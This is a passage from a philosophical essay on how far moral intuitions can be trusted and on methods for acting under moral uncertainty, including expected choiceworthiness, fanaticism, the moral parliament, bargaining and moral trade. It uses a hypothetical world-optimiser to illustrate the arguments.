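The ruler may not be able to choose between theories by looking at ordinary cases. Two people can learn different rules from the same examples, as they can with the word "happy", and Alexander suggests that they can still agree about 99.9 per cent of questions. Suppose that one theory values *x* units of pleasure at *x*, and a second values them at *x* − *x*²/1,000,000. Ten units are worth 10 on the first theory and 9.9999 on the second, and nobody could detect that difference by thinking about everyday lives. But two million units are worth two million on the first theory and minus two million on the second.

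Physicists once had a similar problem with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which make almost identical predictions about falling apples. But their predictions of how far the Sun bends starlight differ by a factor of two. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and Einstein's prediction fitted better. Moral philosophers have no comparable measurement to make. They can describe a universe of hedonium and see how people react, but they disagree about whether such reactions are evidence of anything.

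She could prefer the simpler theory, as physicists often do. That would favour hedonism, which recognises a single good, over a theory that also lists knowledge and friendship as goods. But physicists trust simple theories partly because such theories have often made correct predictions, and moral theories have no comparable record.

The theories do not fit ordinary cases equally well. Common sense lets parents favour their own children, for example, but strict utilitarianism does not. A realist could count this against utilitarianism before considering any extreme case. A utilitarian will reply that the common judgement is wrong, so even this disagreement depends on how far we should trust such judgements.

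### Intuitions about strange cases

Philosophers call a judgement an intuition if it seems right to someone without conscious argument. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) collected some intuitions that critics have used against utilitarianism. One comes from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, where Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would build a world of happy and peaceful people if he had to torture one small child to do it. Alyosha says he would not. Critics conclude that any theory that requires him to torture the child must be false. As Singer says, this argument works only if nobody challenges Alyosha's answer.

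R. M. Hare challenged such answers in a 1979 article. He imagined an island called Juba, where slaves live far better than the free but destitute people of a neighbouring island, and where abolishing slavery would make everyone worse off. A utilitarian has to say that Juba should keep its slaves. Hare expected this to horrify readers and thought it good that it did, because real slave-owners abuse their power and people who hate slavery without exception behave better in practice. But he argued that feelings suited to the real world are no guide to what Juba should do.

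That is a reasonable answer to someone who invents Juba to discredit utilitarianism. It is less reassuring when an optimiser has enough power to create Juba. On Hare's account, she should then set her feelings aside and reason as his archangel would. He based his argument that such reasoning is utilitarian on the meaning of "ought" rather than on intuitions. Anyone who uses the word, he argued, must be willing to make the same judgement about every similar case, including cases in which she is the person who suffers. He thought that someone who really imagines herself in each position will give everyone's preferences the same weight as her own. Many philosophers doubt that the meaning of a word can establish so much. If it can't, the optimiser has replaced her feelings with a method that is no better a guide.

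Singer explains many common intuitions by evolution. David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that people love their children more than their cousins, and their cousins more than strangers, but he could not say why. Natural selection explains this, since closer relatives share more genes. Singer thinks that ideas of fairness grew out of exchanges like those between monkeys, which pick parasites off one another and attack a monkey that fails to return the favour. Other intuitions come from culture. People who no longer believe in Christianity may still feel that suicide is wrong because their parents and teachers felt that way.

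He also cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said this was wrong. They mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm, remembered that the story ruled these out, and often ended by saying they just knew it was wrong. Haidt concluded that the reasons people give for a moral judgement usually come after it.

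Singer argues that a judgement deserves little trust if people would hold it whether or not it was true. He does not claim that evolution makes any moral view true or false. In *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics*, he calls testing theories against intuitions "evidently erroneous".

### Greene's debunking argument

Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, tried to explain why intuitions conflict with utilitarianism in some cases and not in others. Most people would divert a trolley onto a side track to save five people, even though it would kill one person there, but would not push a man in front of it to save them. Some philosophers say pushing him is wrong because it uses him as a means. But in another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the loop. Diverting it also uses him as a means, and most people approve.

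Greene proposes that pushing someone sets off an emotional alarm and pulling a switch does not, because our ancestors knew violence only at close range. He and his colleagues tested this by scanning the brains of 18 people, and later another 32, as they considered several dozen dilemmas. Dilemmas about close-range harm produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, and those about more distant harm in areas associated with reasoning. In one hard dilemma, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry. The parent can smother the baby or let the soldiers find and kill everyone, including the baby. The reasoning areas were more active when people approved of the killing in hard cases like this than when they did not.

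Greene found a similar pattern in attitudes to punishment. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked people about fining a company whose vaccine had killed a child. Most said the fine should be the same whether it would lead to a safer vaccine or make the company stop producing a useful one. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues studied similar cases and found a correlation of 0.98 between people's outrage and the punishment they chose.

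Greene's argument against deontology goes roughly like this:

1. Typical deontological judgements follow emotional alarms.
2. The alarms respond to features such as physical closeness, for reasons in our evolutionary past.
3. Those features make no moral difference.
4. Deontologists such as Kant claim to reach the same judgements by reason, from abstract theories of rights and duties.
5. It would be a remarkable coincidence if reason and the alarms agreed so often.
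6. So the theories are probably rationalisations of the alarms.

He compares the deontologist to a friend called Alice, who explains after each date that the man was witty or self-absorbed. You notice that she has liked every man over six feet four and nobody shorter. You can suspect that height explains her choices without refuting her remarks about wit.

Even if Greene is right about the footbridge, his explanation does not extend easily to hedonium. An optimiser who replaces humanity by pressing a button harms billions of people she will never meet, so the alarm should be quiet, but people are still horrified. Many would also think a universe of hedonium a poor one even if nobody had died to make it, and an alarm against violence cannot explain that. A debunker would need a different explanation, perhaps that people cannot imagine bliss without a person to enjoy it.

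### Objections to Greene

In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) questioned both the evidence and the conclusion. One area associated with emotion, the posterior cingulate, was more active when people gave consequentialist answers to dilemmas about close-range harm. Greene had suggested that consequentialists also rely on emotion, but that it works like a currency to be weighed rather than an alarm. Berker replied that nothing in the experiments supported this distinction.

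The evidence from response times was also weak. Greene and his colleagues reported that people took 6.8 seconds on average to approve of close-range harm and 5.0 seconds to reject it, which suggested that those who approved had to overcome an emotion. But these averages combined very different questions, including whether an architect may push his unpleasant boss off a building to get him out of his life. That is wrong on almost any moral theory, so people can reject it at once. Their quick answers lower the average time for rejections for reasons unrelated to a conflict between emotion and reasoning. Berker concluded that the times, properly calculated, do not confirm Greene's prediction.

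Two other findings are harder to dismiss. In a later experiment, doing a second demanding task while considering hard dilemmas slowed people's consequentialist answers but not their deontological ones. Patients with damage to a brain area associated with emotion were more willing than other people to approve of close-range harm.

Berker's main objection would stand even if every experiment were perfect. If Greene distrusts deontological judgements merely because they are emotional or evolved, his inference is weak, since emotions can be appropriate and evolved capacities such as eyesight can be reliable. If he distrusts them because they respond to something morally irrelevant, as in the third step, he needs to know what is morally relevant. Brain scans can't establish this, so he has to rely on a moral intuition of his own.

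A defender of Greene could answer that science is still useful for discovering what people respond to. Statistics might show that jurors are influenced by a defendant's race, even though they all sincerely deny it. Everyone already agrees that race should not matter, so the discovery discredits the verdicts. An experiment by Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, which Greene cites, works in the same way. They let people share money with an anonymous person who had lost theirs. The average gift was 60 per cent higher when donors had already drawn the recipient's number than when they were about to draw it. Nobody thinks the timing of the draw makes a moral difference. The footbridge case is less clear, because many deontologists do think it matters whether you kill a man with your own hands or redirect a danger that already exists.

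James Woodward and John Allman also defend emotional judgements as useful short cuts, according to *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions*. An experienced nurse, for example, may sense that a patient is in trouble before she can say why. But a short cut is reliable only in conditions like those in which people learned it, so this defence works much better for intuitions about theft and promises than for intuitions about hedonium.

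### Reflective equilibrium

Critics of Hare, Singer and Greene often reply that ethics can only start from intuitions, since even a utilitarian needs to believe that suffering is bad or that five deaths are worse than one. Singer answers that this belief is a rational intuition, like Sidgwick's principle that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. He thinks evolution cannot explain it, because natural selection gave people no general concern for strangers.

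This does not clearly show that utilitarian intuitions have a more reliable origin. Evolution easily explains why people think pain is bad, since animals that did not mind injury would soon have died out. If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, it also discredits the belief that hedonists start from. Singer has also relied on a vivid case. His argument for famine relief begins with a judgement about a drowning child, as Harman (2015) notes in *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics*. Greene classes this as another close-range case, so the duty to save the child seems strong for the same reason that pushing the man off the footbridge seems wrong. It is hard to see why philosophers should extend one judgement to distant strangers and discard the other.

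In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed a method that treats moral intuitions as evidence but allows them to be revised. You begin with your more confident moral judgements and look for principles that fit them. Where the two conflict, you revise whichever you have less reason to keep, and continue until they agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Norman Daniels later defended a wider version that also considers arguments about psychology, society and the origins of moral beliefs.

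Singer objects that Rawls treats moral judgements like scientific data. Scientists try to explain their observations and cannot discard them at will, he argues, whereas a moral theory tells people what to do and might be correct even if it contradicted everything they now believe. He accepts the wider version of Rawls's method if it allows for that possibility, but he thinks it then rules out almost nothing. This criticism is a little harsh, because a method can allow any belief to be wrong and still require a reason for abandoning each one.

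Some positions fall in between. Cameron (2014) argues that any successful account of moral knowledge must rely on intuitions to some extent but also treat them as fallible. He adds that powerful social forces make it hard to tell which intuitions are mistaken. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* uses the brain research to argue for a modest role for intuitions, without giving up reflective equilibrium altogether.

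A person who applies the method to hedonium could give her horror some weight, but less than her judgement that torturing a child is wrong, because she has never encountered anything like hedonium and may be picturing it badly. If her horror faded after careful thought, she could ignore it. If it remained, she would have some reason to think that hedonism leaves something out, though hardly enough to be sure.

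### People with several principles

Alexander suggests that people find an outcome repugnant to the extent that it violates their principles. Someone who cares equally about happiness, freedom and knowledge will find any ideal world based on just one of them repugnant, because it sacrifices the other two. This would explain her horror at hedonium without assuming she has a special faculty for detecting moral truth. If so, an obvious remedy is to adopt a theory with more than one principle.

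W. D. Ross defended such a theory in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He held that people have duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs they have done, repay kindness, distribute good things justly, help others, improve themselves and avoid doing harm. Each duty can give way to a weightier one, but there is no formula for deciding when. In one of Ross's examples, keeping a promise would bring one person 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would bring someone else 1,001. He thought one should obviously keep the promise, although a much larger difference might justify breaking it.

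This gives Ross the same problem as a threshold deontologist who counts lost benefits. An optimiser with vast power can nearly always find a large enough difference, and she will then act much like a utilitarian. Ross might reply that the duty to avoid harm still holds because it is stricter than the duty to do good, but he named no point at which it becomes absolute.

Optimising Ross's account of value can also lead to an extreme outcome. Ross counted virtue, knowledge, pleasure and the distribution of pleasure according to virtue as good, but he was inclined to think that no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue. Someone who optimised the universe by that ranking would pursue virtue first and consider pleasure only to choose between outcomes with equal virtue. She might fill the galaxies with conscientious beings who rarely enjoyed themselves.

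A pluralist who ranks no good above the others can still end up with only one of them. Suppose she values both bliss and knowledge, and each unit of resources buys 1 point of bliss or 0.9 points of knowledge. If the points simply add up, she will spend everything on bliss. But suppose the value of each good is the square root of the resources spent on it. With 100 units, she does best by spending 50 on each, for a total of about 14.1, whereas spending all 100 on either would give her only 10. She chooses both goods in this case because each additional unit of resources spent on a good adds less value than the one before.

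Isaiah Berlin went further than Ross and argued, in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and later essays, that some of the greatest human goods conflict by their nature. Complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak unprotected, and a society that always shows mercy cannot always do justice. Berlin thought that no common measure determines the right balance, and that the idea of a world containing every good in full makes no sense. He also feared that people who expected to make humanity just and happy for ever would think hardly any sacrifice too great. He recommended compromises that prevent the worst suffering.

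The argument's fourth premise does not apply to Berlin's pluralism, because his view has no ideal world to compare with those of other theories. The drawback is that it gives little guidance. If an optimiser asks how much liberty to give up for how much equality, Berlin can tell her little more than that either choice involves a real loss. A pluralist who does supply an exact rule for balancing goods has one more theory with its own ideal world. That world may be much less frightening than hedonium, since it probably contains people with rich and varied lives, but a total hedonist would still call it a near-total loss.

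### Whether reflection would bring agreement

People have thought very little about ideal worlds, and their views might converge if they thought longer. Derek Parfit, who argued that the best versions of three major theories converge, ended *Reasons and Persons* by observing that non-religious ethics was still very young and that nobody could predict whether people would reach agreement, as they do in mathematics. He thought it was "not irrational to have high hopes". In *On What Matters* he claimed that people would hold largely similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts and nothing distorted their thinking.

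In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan examines the widely defended thesis that moral realism is false if there are fundamental moral disagreements, meaning ones that would persist among people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. If such people still disagreed about hedonium, the thesis would imply that there are no objective moral facts. But a realist can reject the thesis. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* describes a realist who expects people's values never to converge but thinks that one set of values is true anyway. It also describes an anti-realist who expects everyone to reach the same ideals but denies that this makes them true.

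Moorhouse and MacAskill are less hopeful than Parfit. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), they ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that even a dictator probably would, given good enough conditions for reflection.

They doubt that moral progress so far is much evidence for this. Many countries have moved towards democracy and equal rights, but people with modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. The change may also have depended on who won the Second World War, or on the economic advantages of liberal societies, which might disappear if human labour lost its value. And reform has often relied on protest by the people who were suffering, but chickens cannot protest, and someone could design digital minds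 that never complain.

In their main argument, they consider realism and subjectivism in turn. If realism is true, people who reflect well may discover the same moral truth, but it will probably seem strange or even alien to most of them. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can sincerely believe that something is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. If so, people may learn the truth and ignore it, as many already do when they accept that they should give more to charity. If not, they may avoid learning it, much as people avoid a lecture about charity because it might persuade them to give.

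If subjectivism is true, people are more easily motivated to act morally, because morality is closer to what they already want. But they have less reason to expect agreement. Two people might both become classical utilitarians after long reflection and still disagree about which experiences are best, including experiences that no human has ever had. On a subjectivist view, no fact about the experiences settles this disagreement. Anyone who rejects utilitarianism must also decide which other goods matter and how to trade them off. People also differ in how they reflect, such as how much weight they give their first reactions and how far they are willing to move from their present views. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore see no reason why different people should arrive at the same detailed view.

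Parfit's claim is partly compatible with Moorhouse and MacAskill's, since he was describing what people would believe in ideal conditions and they are asking what powerful people will do. The two claims conflict most over subjectivism, which Parfit rejected. The 2020 survey is some evidence against Parfit's claim, because it found no dominant theory among philosophers, many of whom reflect on ethics for a living. But a career is short compared with the millions of years of simulated thought that Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine advanced AI might make possible.

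Their argument against subjectivist agreement is strongest for people with linear theories, who lose nearly everything if the details are slightly wrong. Someone who thinks value has a low upper limit does not need others to share her exact view, because people who disagree about the best possible experience might all provide enough of what she cares about. The realist half of the argument can also be challenged, since a believer who thinks God gave people a conscience to guide them has no reason to expect the moral truth to be alien.

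Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that people would act on what they would conclude after long reflection. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but suspect that after countless years of earnest thought you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger. Most people would buy the present anyway. A wiser version of yourself might struggle to explain why you shouldn't, which Moorhouse and MacAskill compare to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

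## Acting under uncertainty between moral theories

Someone with the power to remake the world may have to act before knowing which moral theory is true. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, to distinguish it from uncertainty about the facts. They have proposed several methods for making decisions under moral uncertainty, and these can lead to very different worlds.

Suppose an agent choosing which world to create is 60 per cent confident in hedonistic utilitarianism and 40 per cent confident in preference utilitarianism. The ideal world under hedonistic utilitarianism is made of hedonium, matter that feels bliss but desires nothing. Under preference utilitarianism, it is full of minds that get everything they desire but feel nothing. The agent could instead create a modest world, where people lead happy lives and get most of what they want. Both theories assign extinction a value of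 0.

| World | Score on theory A | Score on theory B |
|---|---|---|
| A's ideal world | 100 | 0 |
| B's ideal world | 0 | 100 |
| Modest world | 70 | 70 |

### Following the likeliest theory

The simplest method is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be true. She would then create A's ideal world, despite a 40 per cent chance that it is worthless. She would do so even if the modest world scored 99 on both theories, because neither theory ranks it first.

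MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object to this with the case of Susan, a doctor with one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would either save the woman but leave her with half her healthy level of welfare, or cure the chimpanzee completely. Giving each patient half the dose would save both but leave each with slightly less than half their healthy level. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare matters as much as a human's and that it does not matter at all. Splitting the dose is slightly wrong on both views, but each of the other choices is extremely wrong on one of them. MacAskill and colleagues think she should split it. If they are right, a method that always selects an option that at least one theory ranks first must be mistaken.

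The method's result also depends on how you count theories. Suppose our decision-maker learns that hedonism has two versions, which measure the intensity of pleasure differently, and finds them equally plausible. She now has 30 per cent confidence in each, so theory B becomes her favourite and under the method she should create B's ideal world, even though her total confidence in hedonism hasn't changed.

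Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the method in 2014, proposed counting two versions of a theory as one if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. They also let less likely theories decide when the favourite permits several options. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this way of counting leaves people with very little confidence in even their favourite theory. In their example, Tracy is 98 per cent sure that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off, but her confidence is spread evenly over 98 versions of this view, which disagree only in rare cases. Each version gets 1 per cent, so her favourite theory is utilitarianism, at 2 per cent. Someone with vast power is in a worse position than Tracy, because they must choose an exact use for every piece of matter, and even very similar versions of hedonism may disagree about that choice.

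A related method is to choose the option most likely to be right, however many theories support it. In our example, this is again A's ideal world. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give an example where the two methods differ. Kira is choosing her dinner and has 40 per cent confidence that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that the welfare of animals such as pigs matters but that of clams does not, 10 per cent that all animals matter, and 20 per cent that eating pork is always wrong. The pork pie is best according to her favourite theory, but the linguine with clams is most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Neither method selects the lentil curry, which is only 30 per cent likely to be permissible but is the one dish that is not seriously wrong on any of the views.

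### Averaging the scores

MacAskill and colleagues prefer a method that considers how much is at stake. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a particular theory. To find its expected choiceworthiness, you multiply its score on each theory by your confidence in that theory, then add the results:

$$\text{A's ideal world: } 0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 0 = 60$$

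$$\text{B's ideal world: } 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 100 = 40$$

$$\text{Modest world: } 0.6 \times 70 + 0.4 \times 70 = 70$$

She should therefore create the modest world, and would switch to A's ideal world only if she became more than 70 per cent confident in A.

Economists and philosophers commonly recommend the same kind of calculation for uncertainty about facts, and MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty should be handled the same way. They imagine Sophie, who thinks it is wrong to eat a person but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different methods, she might have to put a great deal of effort into working out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

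It can be reasonable to assign probabilities to moral theories even if each theory is simply true or false and chance plays no part. In the same way, someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of pi can reasonably pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7.

A more serious difference, raised in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025), is that a gambler can measure every possible result in dollars, but rival moral theories may have no common unit.

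### Putting theories on one scale

The calculation above assumed that a point on theory A is worth as much as a point on theory B, but nothing in either theory supports this. A hedonist can compare two amounts of pleasure without knowing how either compares with the value another theory gives a satisfied desire. If we multiply all of A's scores by ten, A still ranks every world and every gamble in the same order, but the expected scores become 600 for A's ideal world, 448 for the modest world and 40 for B's ideal world. If we multiply B's scores by ten instead, they become 60, 322 and 400. Any of the three worlds can therefore come out best without a change in the decision-maker's beliefs or in what either theory values.

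Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with three utilitarian views that a person finds equally likely:

| Future | No limit on good or bad | Limits on both | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average score of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. A guaranteed common-sense utopia is therefore as good as a gamble with a 53 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 47 per cent chance of extinction.

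They then compare two plans. The safe plan has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, 5 per cent of eutopia and 5 per cent of extinction. The risky plan has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of dystopia. If we give eutopia and dystopia the scores of the best and worst feasible futures, the safe plan averages 0.53 and the risky plan about −333.

This scale treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally large on all three views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find implausible. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On the unlimited view, the best feasible future then became vastly better than any familiar benefit. To keep that future's score at 1, a person would have had to cut the weight she gave the unlimited view in ordinary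 decisions to less than a billionth of what it had been, simply because the universe was larger than she had thought.

They also suggest comparing the views in pairs. The first and third views both count suffering without limit, so they plausibly give the worst feasible future the same value. Matching their scores for that future means multiplying all the first view's scores by 10,000. The second and third views plausibly give good futures the same value, so their scores can stay as they are. With the same figures as before, the safe plan now averages about 167 and the risky plan about 1,667.

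Another method equalises the variance of each view's scores, which measures how widely they are spread over possible futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that it makes the plans almost equally attractive, with the safe one slightly ahead. They draw no firm conclusion about which plan is better, but they think the most plausible scales give the unlimited view more influence over choices between good futures. That makes averaging less likely to favour modest worlds, because the unlimited view is linear and gives such worlds almost no value.

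### Fanaticism

A theory can dominate the average even if she is almost certain it is false. Suppose she has 0.1 per cent confidence in a theory C, which gives its own ideal world a million points and everything else 0. Theories A and B both give C's ideal world 0, but its expected score is still 1,000, compared with just under 70 for the modest world. If she goes by the average, she should therefore optimise the world for C. If C gave its ideal world infinite value, as some believers do with salvation, any confidence in it above zero would be enough.

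*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a rescue robot in a burning building. One person has collapsed in the room on the right, and there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are behind a closed door on the left. The robot has time for only one room. On a utilitarian theory, the left room scores −1 and the right −2, because going left saves two people on average. On a theory with a very strong duty to help anyone in plain danger, the left room scores −10,000 and the right −1,000. If the robot has 99 per cent confidence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in the other theory, the expected scores are −100.99 for the left and −11.98 for the right, so it goes right.

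Szabo and colleagues prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is, by their definition, as fanatical as a method can be. They propose two alternatives. One discards some of the most extreme scores before averaging the rest. The other chooses the option with the highest median score, weighting each theory by your confidence in it. They prove that the median method is not fanatical at all, and it would send the robot to the left.

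But the median method would also select A's ideal world over the modest one. A has more than half of her confidence, so the median score of A's ideal world is 100, and B's score of 0 has no effect. With only two theories, the method follows the likelier one. This prevents a theory with 1 per cent of her confidence from determining the choice, but it also means that a theory with 40 per cent can have no influence.

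It is hard to say where reasonable caution ends and fanaticism begins. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves describes someone who is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is permissible but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is seriously wrong. Many people think she should avoid meat, just as she should lock her bicycle even if a thief probably won't come past. The same reasoning, applied to a smaller probability and a greater wrong, leads to theory C.

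### A parliament of theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote on what you should do. In our example, A would have 60 delegates and B 40.

Under ordinary majority voting, A's delegates could choose their own ideal world without consulting the others. Newberry and Ord instead have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. If both sides voted for their own ideal worlds, A's delegates would expect a score of 60 and B's delegates 40. The modest world gives each side 70, so all the delegates have a reason to vote for it. The option with the most votes then wins, without a lottery. Real politicians would soon notice the trick, but Newberry and Ord point out that imaginary delegates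 can be assumed to keep believing in the lottery.

This method needs no common scale, because each delegate compares options only by her own theory. It also resists fanaticism. Theory C would have one delegate in a thousand, and she would gain no extra votes if its ideal world were worth a billion points instead of a million.

A parliament can be inconsistent, however. Suppose three theories have equal numbers of delegates and rank three worlds like this:

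| | First theory | Second theory | Third theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Worst | Z | X | Y |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. Newberry and Ord say that this cycle disappears if the parliament makes all of a person's choices at once, but that such a decision would be impossibly complicated. Choosing the whole future of the universe comes close to being such a decision. They also cite a result by Nick Beckstead about uncertainty over facts, which suggests that avoiding fanaticism has a drawback, because any method must be reckless about tiny probabilities, excessively timid, or inconsistent in the same cyclic way.

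### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the delegates' negotiations with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. In our example, you choose the option that maximises

$$(u_A - d_A)^{0.6} \times (u_B - d_B)^{0.4}$$

Here *u* is the option's score on each theory, and *d* is the score of the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails. The exponents are her confidence in each theory. If we multiplied all of A's scores by ten, every option's result would rise by the same factor, so the ranking would not change.

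Suppose first that failure would give each theory its worst available score, 0. The modest world then gets 70, and each ideal world gets 0 because one of the numbers being multiplied is 0. The best lottery between the two ideal worlds, which gives A's ideal world a 60 per cent chance, gets only about 51, so she should choose the modest world.

The bargaining is hypothetical, so she has to assume a disagreement point, which is what happens if bargaining fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention another possible one, a 60 per cent chance of A's ideal world and a 40 per cent chance of B's. The formula then recommends about a 12 per cent chance of A's ideal world and an 88 per cent chance of the modest one.

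The disagreement point could also be doing nothing. The method considers only options that every theory ranks at least as high as the disagreement point, so she could not choose a world that one of her theories regards as outright harm. This is a strong protection against extreme optimisation, but it applies however little confidence she has in the theory. A theory on which every change to nature is for the worse could block almost anything she wanted to do, even if she had only 0.1 per cent confidence in it.

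Bargaining is also insensitive to stakes when there are only two options. Greaves calculates that, under bargaining, the person with doubts about meat should eat it with 90 per cent probability, however wrong that might be. Bargaining works better when several issues are open at once. In another of her examples, someone is equally confident in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between donating to local people in need and donating to efforts to prevent human extinction. The donation decision matters far more than the killing decision under utilitarianism, and far less under common-sense morality. Under bargaining, she should let the two die and donate to preventing extinction.

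Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Bargaining is attractive partly because it can recommend dividing money between charities favoured by different theories. But Greaves observes that people are just as inclined to hedge when they are unsure only about the facts, and bargaining between theories cannot explain that.

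Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining with the case of Jane, who is equally torn between total utilitarianism and the view that it is wrong to have children. If she splits her savings between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, the effects cancel out. Malaria nets are worthwhile under both theories, though not the best option under either. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should spend everything on nets, as two sensible people who each held one of these views would agree to do.

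*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested which kind of compromise ordinary people prefer. The study asked participants to advise a local health department that served three groups of equal size. In each scenario, they chose the "best compromise" from three proposals, which might shorten waiting times, lengthen lives or make medical visits cheaper. For example, one proposal might save two groups $101 per visit and the third group $1, while another saved every group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201) and so scores higher on Nash's formula.

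In the main set of 19,657 scenarios, adding and multiplying led to different choices in 162, or 0.8 per cent. In a set with more varied numbers, the choices differed about 17 per cent of the time. Participants saw no charts, one of two kinds of chart, or both, with 102 people in each condition. Where the two methods led to different choices, people strongly preferred the proposal with the larger product.

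This is limited support for bargaining between theories. The word "compromise" may have encouraged participants to look for something every group could accept. They were also dividing benefits among people, who, unlike theories, can complain of unfair treatment. Multiplying the benefits also gives the same ranking as adding them up with each extra dollar counting for less, so a participant who thought the first $50 mattered more than the second $50 could have made the same choice on utilitarian grounds.

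### When one theory sees little value in the compromise

The modest world did well because it scored 70 on both theories. If theory A is linear and the modest world uses only a small part of the universe, that world might score 1 on A and still score 70 on B. The table compares the verdicts, with both theories on a scale from 0 to 100 and the worst available scores as the disagreement point.

| Method | Modest world scores 70 on both | Modest world scores 1 on A, 70 on B |
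|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | A's ideal world | A's ideal world |
| Option most likely to be right | A's ideal world | A's ideal world |
| Highest median | A's ideal world | A's ideal world |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Modest world | A's ideal world |
| Parliament | Modest world | A's ideal world |
| Bargaining | Modest world | 60% chance of A's ideal world, 40% chance of B's |

None of the methods now selects the modest world. Its expected choiceworthiness falls to 28.6, and A's delegates will not give up an expected score of 60 for a score of 1. Bargaining gives each theory's preferred world a share of the probability, but whichever world results will be worthless on the other theory. Moral uncertainty therefore discourages extreme optimisation only if she has an option that is fairly good on all her main theories.

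### Whether uncertainty changes what she ought to do

The philosophers Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject the search for a method of acting under moral uncertainty. As Greaves summarises their view, a person ought to do what the correct moral theory requires, whatever that person believes. If hedonism is true, our decision-maker would therefore be required to create hedonium even if she is nearly certain that hedonism is false.

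Weatherson objects that the search makes a fetish of morality. He argues that good people care about helping the needy and keeping their promises, not about doing the right thing as such. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person cares about both, and that if she discovers something she does is wrong, this should move her to care about whatever makes it wrong.

Weatherson also gives the example of Bob, who could stop at an art gallery on his way home. Bob knows he won't enjoy the art, but he thinks it possible, though unlikely, that seeing beautiful things is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home, and concludes that uncertainty about what is good for us does not change what we should do. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a visit would take up time Bob could enjoy in some other way. If he had two equally easy routes home and only one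 passed beautiful buildings, they think he should take that one.

They also return to Susan and her two patients. Suppose she could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought for years about how much chimpanzees matter morally. It seems obvious that she should buy it before deciding. But whichever view of chimpanzees is correct, it would be slightly better to keep the $5 and give the whole dose to the right patient, so Harman and Weatherson's position cannot easily explain why she should buy the letter.

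If Harman and Weatherson are nevertheless right, the possibility that her theory is false gives an optimiser no reason to hold back.

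## Dividing resources and limiting optimisation

When different people hold rival moral theories, rather than one person being undecided between them, they can actually bargain with each other. They can divide the world's resources so that nobody has to live in another person's ideal world. They can also agree that nobody will pursue their own ideal world to its limit.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because farmed animals suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to people in poor countries, but he eats meat because he thinks animals do not matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth the small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves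 for animals.

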